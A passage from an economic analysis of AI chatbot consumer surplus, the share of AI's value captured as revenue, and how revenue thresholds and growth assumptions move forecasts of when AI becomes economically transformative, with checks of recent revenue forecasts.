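| March 2026 | 115 million | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | at least 122 million (implied) | slightly lower than in March | $183 billion |

The 2024 figure of $97 billion is the least reliable. It uses the same $98 as the July 2025 survey, so it seems to combine a 2025 valuation with the number of users in late 2024. A smaller survey in December 2024 found that half of users would have given up AI for about 50 cents a month. The average may have been much higher, but $97 billion is probably still too high for 2024.

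### Problems with the survey

The value users place on AI varies widely. In March 2026 the median was only $11.48, so half of users would have given up AI for a month for that amount or less. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The average of $124.50 is the right figure for calculating a total, but at least $60 of it comes from the 12 percent of people who refused even $500.

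Some of them may depend on AI for their work and mean what they said. Others may have refused only because the money wasn't real. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and that people who join online surveys may be keener on technology than others. They expect such errors to affect every survey similarly, which would make the estimated growth more reliable than the estimated level.

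Survey answers also depend on how the question is asked, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Someone might refuse to give up a chatbot for less than $40 a month but cancel it if the price rose above $15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that surveys should measure the first amount because users already have the tools. That seems reasonable for measuring what people would lose if AI disappeared. But a company could collect at most $15 a month from this person, so the survey may overstate how much revenue AI companies are leaving uncollected.

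The estimate may also be too low, for three reasons. The researchers counted everyone who refused $500 as if AI were worth exactly $500 to them. Doing without AI for a year might be more than twelve times as bad as doing without it for a month. People may also forget about AI inside other products, such as the summaries in search results.

About half of the respondents used AI for work, which makes the total harder to interpret. An accountant who would demand $300 to give up AI may be thinking of the salary that depends on it. GDP already includes some of that benefit through the employer's output, so adding the whole surplus to GDP would count part of it twice.

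### Free tools and downloadable models

Whether someone pays for a subscription is a weak guide to how much they value AI. After accounting for other differences, such as how often people used AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the median value subscribers placed on it was only $2.90 a month higher than for non-subscribers. Regular users valued AI at $36.90 a month more than infrequent users. A company's consumer revenue may therefore reflect where it sets the limits on free use more than how useful its chatbot is.

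Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further weaken the link between use and revenue. Someone who runs one on a home computer pays for hardware and electricity but pays the developer nothing. Epoch AI found that when a model sets a new best performance, an open-weight model that runs on consumer hardware matches it within about a year. Open-weight models also limit what other companies can charge, because customers can switch to a free model if the price difference gets too large.

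Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks. The leading companies' newer models are smarter and cheaper to run at any given level of performance, so they can compete on price. That should help them keep their customers, but it would do less for the capture share, since a company that matches a rival's low price still passes most of the benefit on to its customers.

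### How much innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American businesses outside farming captured about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Brynjolfsson and colleagues round this up to 3 percent. Nordhaus's 2005 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the analysis to individual industries.

The 2 percent comes from two other estimates. Innovators collected about 7 percent of the gain at first, and competition then reduced their extra profits by about 20 percent a year. At those rates, an innovator would keep less than 1 percent of the yearly gain after ten years, while customers kept benefiting.

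Nordhaus, however, measured profit beyond a normal return on investment, while the capture share used for revenue thresholds measures sales. Suppose customers would pay up to $500 for an AI service. They pay $100, and the company spends $90 to provide it, including a normal return for investors. Society gains $410, and the company keeps $10 of that, or 2.4 percent, which is close to Nordhaus's result. But the company's revenue is 20 percent of the $500. A forecaster who used 2 percent as the capture share in this case would set the revenue threshold ten times too low.

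AI companies might keep more of the value they create than innovators usually do, since they have few close rivals and computing power is scarce. Charging by use also helps, because customers who get more out of AI usually pay more for it.

Other evidence suggests they will keep less. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that a model loses its earning power within months because customers switch to a better one, even if the old model's price stays the same, whereas an inventor with a patent could expect years of protection. Chatbots also seem easy to replace. The average respondent in the March 2026 survey used 2.6 different AI products, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

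The survey implies that AI companies collected at most 11 percent of the total value of their consumer products in 2025, when worldwide consumer revenue was about $14.2 billion and American users alone had a surplus of $116 billion. Greenblatt's tenfold multiplier is based on a similar share, but it also requires the benefits to show up in GDP, and most of these don't. Businesses also provide much of AI companies' revenue, and nobody has run a similar survey of them.

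Suppose a forecaster would call AI transformative once it created $6 trillion of value a year, or 5 percent of world GDP. The revenue threshold could then be anywhere from less than today's AI revenue to 15 times as much.

| Capture share | Revenue when AI creates $6 trillion of value | Multiple of the $200 billion base | Value that today's revenue would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $120 billion | 0.6 | $10 trillion |
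| 10% | $600 billion | 3 | $2 trillion |
| 50% | $3 trillion | 15 | $400 billion |

The last column makes both extremes hard to believe. At 2 percent, AI would already be creating value equal to 8 percent of world GDP, and neither the productivity figures nor the surveys show anything close to that. At 50 percent, customers worldwide would be getting only $200 billion in value beyond what they paid. American chatbot users alone report $183 billion of such value, which would leave almost nothing for businesses and everyone abroad.

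A rough calculation for the United States puts the capture share in between, at about 21 percent. It assumes that $100 billion of revenue adds $300 billion to GDP (the multiplier of 3 that best fits recent productivity growth) and that users get another $183 billion of value that GDP doesn't count. The share would be 35 percent with a multiplier of 1 and 8 percent with a multiplier of 10. At 21 percent, AI would create $6 trillion of value when revenue reached about $1.3 trillion.

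### What GDP misses

GDP values things at what people pay for them, so it mostly ignores the benefit of a free chatbot. GDP can even fall when people are better off. If a family stops paying a tutor $200 a month because a chatbot does the job for free, measured spending drops by $200 a month until the family spends the money on something else.

Price statistics can miss improvements in the AI that people do pay for. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks consumer software prices by following the same products over time, without adjusting for quality. Applied to Zhu's data, that method would show AI prices falling 7 percent a year, while the hedonic index, which adjusts for quality, shows them falling 40 percent. If a chatbot became much better at the same price, the statistics would not count the improvement and would understate real output growth. This matters less for AI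 that businesses buy, because its benefits can still appear in what those businesses produce.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues want to add such benefits to a broader measure called GDP-B (B for benefits). The surplus of American users grew by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, which is about 0.2 percent of US GDP. Counting all of it would have raised that year's growth by about 0.2 percentage points, so the unmeasured benefits of free chatbots do not yet amount to an economic transformation.

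Unpaid benefits could hide a transformative impact later, and it would be hard to detect with the present survey. Even if every American aged 18 to 64 used AI and refused to give it up for $500 a month, the estimated surplus would be about $1.2 trillion a year, less than 4 percent of US GDP. The researchers would have to offer people more money to detect a larger surplus.

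## How the choice of threshold moves the date

If AI revenue tripled every year, it would rise from a threshold of $1 trillion a year to one of $120 trillion in about four years and four months. If growth slowed along the path that Ege Erdil thinks most plausible, the same rise would take about 36 years. The choice between these thresholds can therefore move the forecast date by a few years or by several decades, depending on how fast the forecaster expects revenue to grow.

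### Dates under steady growth

If revenue grows by the same factor every year, one formula gives the date for any threshold:

*t* = ln(*T* ÷ *R*) ÷ ln(*g*)

Here *t* is the wait in years, *T* is the threshold, *R* is the base of $200 billion a year in late 2026, and *g* is the growth factor. Take Erdil's $20 trillion for remote work, with revenue tripling every year:

*T* ÷ *R* = 20,000 ÷ 200 = 100

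*t* = ln 100 ÷ ln 3 = 4.61 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 4.2 years

Counting from the start of December 2026, that is February 2031. The table gives the wait in years for six thresholds, with the date in brackets, and includes the pace of OpenAI and Anthropic this autumn, a factor of about 2.4.

| Threshold | *g* = 3 | *g* = 2.4 | *g* = 2 | *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1.5 (May 2028) | 1.8 (October 2028) | 2.3 (March 2029) | 4.0 (November 2030) |
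| $2 trillion | 2.1 (January 2029) | 2.6 (July 2029) | 3.3 (March 2030) | 5.7 (August 2032) |
| $10 trillion | 3.6 (June 2030) | 4.5 (May 2031) | 5.6 (July 2032) | 9.6 (July 2036) |
| $20 trillion | 4.2 (February 2031) | 5.3 (March 2032) | 6.6 (July 2033) | 11.4 (April 2038) |
| $60 trillion | 5.2 (February 2032) | 6.5 (June 2033) | 8.2 (February 2035) | 14.1 (December 2040) |
| $120 trillion | 5.8 (September 2032) | 7.3 (March 2034) | 9.2 (February 2036) | 15.8 (September 2042) |

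At a constant growth rate, making a threshold ten times higher delays the date by the same amount whatever the starting level. The delay is 2.1 years if revenue triples every year, 3.3 years if it doubles and 5.7 years if it grows by 50 percent. Greenblatt's $2 trillion and Erdil's $20 trillion thresholds, which differ only in the assumed capture share, would therefore be reached about two years apart if revenue tripled every year.

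The growth rate can easily matter more than the threshold. Revenue growing by 50 percent a year would reach $1 trillion in November 2030, five months after revenue tripling every year would reach $10 trillion. For the $20 trillion threshold, growth by a factor of 2.1 a year instead of 3 would delay the date as much as multiplying the threshold by ten.

An error in the assumed growth rate also shifts the date more when the threshold is higher. If revenue doubles each year instead of tripling, it reaches $1 trillion only ten months later but $120 trillion almost three and a half years later.

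### When growth slows

All of these dates depend on growth never slowing, even in the last year before revenue reaches $120 trillion, when tripling would mean adding $80 trillion. Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

In his essay for Epoch AI, Erdil projected that revenue would grow more slowly than an exponential but faster than a straight line, because he expected AI companies' growth to slow as internet companies' growth had. In his projection, the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time revenue doubles, so each doubling takes about 1.43 times (1 ÷ 0.7) as long as the one before.

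Suppose that the generative AI market is tripling every year now and slows in this way. The first doubling, to $400 billion, takes 0.63 years, or less than eight months. The second takes 11 months and the third 15. The seventh takes more than five years, and the tenth nearly 16. Adding up the doublings gives

*t* = 0.63 × (1.43^*n* − 1) ÷ 0.43

where *n* is the number of doublings between the base and the threshold. Reaching $20 trillion takes 6.64 doublings, and so about 14 years instead of 4.2.

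The 30 percent is only one assumption. Linear growth is a more extreme case, in which the growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. Here it would add about $317 billion of revenue every year. The table shows the wait in years for different slowdowns, all starting from the same base and the same first doubling.

| Threshold | No slowdown | Growth rate falls 10% per doubling | Falls 30% (Erdil's path) | Falls 50% (straight line) |
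|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| $2 trillion | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| $10 trillion | 3.6 | 4.6 | 9.5 | 31 |
| $20 trillion | 4.2 | 5.8 | 14 | 62 |
| $60 trillion | 5.2 | 7.8 | 26 | 189 |
| $120 trillion | 5.8 | 9.3 | 38 | 378 |

The slowdown barely changes the date for $1 trillion. Revenue would reach it in October 2028 on Erdil's path, and in the first half of 2029 even on the straight line. On Erdil's path, revenue would then reach $20 trillion in early 2041 and $120 trillion around the start of 2065. With the slowdown, the disagreement about capture share shifts the date by 11 years, compared with two years under steady tripling.

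Erdil thought the exact figure of 30 percent didn't matter to his case, because any slowdown on top of the exponential trend would put full automation of remote work decades away. That seems too strong. If growth fell by 10 percent with each doubling, revenue would grow from today's level to $20 trillion in less than six years. His projection from early 2025 needed seven or eight doublings of Nvidia's revenue, with the first taking about a year. The same slowdown would stretch that to 10 to 12 years, which is still short of several decades.

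You and Bye sketch another way for growth to slow, in which revenue goes from tripling each year to doubling, then to growing by 50 percent, and finally to the 20–30 percent growth typical of mature technology giants. They don't say how long each stage would last. If the market spent one year at each of the first three rates and then grew by 25 percent a year, it would reach $1 trillion in August 2028 and $20 trillion after about 14 years, much as on Erdil's path. But it would reach $120 trillion after 22 years instead of 38, because growth would never fall below 25 percent.

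These paths would be hard to tell apart at first. A year from now, revenue would be $600 billion if the market kept tripling and about $550 billion on Erdil's path. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty about the market's size today. After two years, the figures would be $1.8 trillion and about $1.1 trillion, and after three years, $5.4 trillion and $1.7 trillion. So two forecasters could agree about nearly everything in 2027 and still differ by 32 years on when AI revenue will match today's world economy.

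Slow growth also makes it important whether the threshold is fixed. The $120 trillion is world GDP today, and the world economy normally grows by about 3 percent a year. If revenue triples every year, catching the economy as it grows takes only about two months longer than reaching $120 trillion. On Erdil's path, the world economy would be about $370 trillion by the time AI revenue reached $120 trillion, so AI companies' sales would equal roughly a third of GDP. They would never catch up. Their sales would peak at about 40 percent of GDP late in the century, and then grow more slowly than the economy. (This assumes that AI doesn't speed up economic growth, which would be strange at that size.)

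### Smaller choices

Forecasters also have to choose what to count as AI revenue today. If revenue grows steadily, a given choice shifts the forecast date by the same amount whether the threshold is $1 trillion or $120 trillion.

| Choice | *g* = 3 | *g* = 2 | *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base of $400 billion instead of $200 billion | 8 months earlier | 12 months earlier | 21 months earlier |
| Only Anthropic's $81 billion instead of the whole market | 10 months later | 16 months later | 27 months later |
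| Twelve-month sales instead of run rate | 5 months later | 6 months later | 6 months later |
| Threshold ten times higher | 25 months later | 40 months later | 68 months later |

Counting one company's revenue instead of the whole industry's moves the date less than a tenfold change in the threshold does. This comparison assumes that Anthropic grows at the same rate as the rest of the industry, but Larsen's argument started from one company because it was growing much faster than the others.

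The base matters more if growth slows as revenue rises. On Erdil's path, starting from $400 billion would bring the date for $20 trillion forward by nearly five years and the date for $120 trillion by about 12, if the larger market were also still tripling. An error in the base that would shift the date by a few months under steady growth could therefore be one of the main sources of uncertainty when growth is slowing.

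The base and the growth rate should also come from the same market. EconoTimes' *AI Software Revenue to Top $200 Billion in 2026, Omdia Forecasts* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia expects AI software revenue of more than $200 billion in 2026. This figure is similar to the base used here but does not confirm it, because Omdia is counting a broader market, which has only about doubled since 2024. Growth at that rate, about 41 percent a year, would take revenue to $1 trillion in the summer of 2031, three years later than tripling every year would. Omdia expects revenue from generative AI alone to rise by 139 percent in 2026, a factor of about 2.4. Applying the 41 percent rate to a base for generative AI would therefore give much later dates just because it mixes two definitions.

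### Forecasts that can already be checked

Long-range dates are still untested, but several people made forecasts for 2025 and 2026. In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $17 billion in December 2025. The outcome was $30.5 billion, according to Sage, which ran the forecasting survey. Seven forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a similar answer to *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024). Their median was $15.7 billion, with the middle half of their probability between $8.7 billion and $29.8 billion, so the outcome was slightly above that range.

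More than half of Cotra's error may have come from her starting figure. Sage had told participants that the three companies were earning about $4.5 billion at the end of 2024, and Cotra multiplied this by nearly 4. A friend later told her the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The same multiplier would have given $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer.

Her forecast was 44 percent too low, but the error looks smaller when measured in time. If revenue grew at a constant percentage rate from $6.4 billion to $30.5 billion during 2025, it reached her figure of $17 billion in mid-August, about four and a half months earlier than she predicted.

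For December 2026, Cotra's median for the same three companies was $110 billion, with a 20 percent chance of less than $60 billion and a 20 percent chance of more than $300 billion. She called this roughly a fivefold rise, which would be about $150 billion, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times $30.5 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $110 billion around late August, even without xAI. If Anthropic keeps up its pace since July and OpenAI's revenue stays flat, the two will end the year at about $144 billion.

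Adding xAI is difficult because it now belongs to SpaceX, whose AI segment also includes the social network X and computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google. The segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, or about $30 billion a year, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Anthropic pays for its lease out of its own sales, so adding the whole segment would count some money twice. xAI's revenue before the takeover was below $1 billion a year, according to You and Bye, which suggests that leaving it out doesn't change the comparison much.

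The companies' own forecasts were no more accurate. In late 2025 Anthropic was aiming for as much as $26 billion in revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic targets gigantic $26 billion in revenue by the end of 2026*. Its annualised revenue passed that level by the end of March. EconoTimes reports that its actual sales were $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year, so the target was far too low on either measure.

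Early in 2026, Epoch AI extended the two leading companies' revenue trends and calculated that Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in August, at about $43 billion. You and Bye's figures imply that the two were already about level at the end of March, at roughly $28 billion each. Epoch AI also fitted a curve in which Anthropic grew only sevenfold a year. That curve matched the past data somewhat better but put the crossover in December, even further from March.

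Analysts who followed the whole market were surprised too. 李 reports that Exponential View's team began 2026 expecting growth to slow, but Anthropic's surge kept growth close to 200 percent a year.

OpenAI, by contrast, was 20 percent short of its target at the end of November, which implies a target of about $62 billion. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2 and customers who weren't spending more. If OpenAI returned to the growth it had planned for 2026, a factor of 2.2 a year, it would make up the shortfall in three to four months. But if revenue stays flat, the growth factor is 1 and the formula gives no date, because ln 1 is zero.

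| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, three companies, end of 2025 | $15.7 billion | $30.5 billion | 5 months too late |
| Cotra, three companies, December 2025 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion | 4–5 months too late |
| Anthropic's own target for 2026 | up to $26 billion | $81 billion by the end of October | 9 months too late |
| Epoch AI, Anthropic level with OpenAI | August 2026 | about March 2026 | 5 months too late |
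| Cotra, three companies, December 2026 | $110 billion | heading for about $144 billion without xAI | 4 months too late |
| Larsen's trend, Anthropic, end of 2026 | $100 billion | heading for about $94 billion | 1 month too early |
| OpenAI's own target, November 2026 | about $62 billion | $50 billion | too early, by an unknown amount |

Most of these seven forecasts were too cautious, but they are not independent tests, because the three forecasts for 2026 that were too late all missed the surge in Anthropic's revenue in the spring.

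The forecasts also looked only about a year ahead, so even a large error in the growth rate had little time to compound. Larsen's trend is the best example. It was off by only a month at $100 billion, but its next point is $1 trillion at the end of 2027. At Anthropic's pace since July, the company would reach that level in September 2029, 20 months late.
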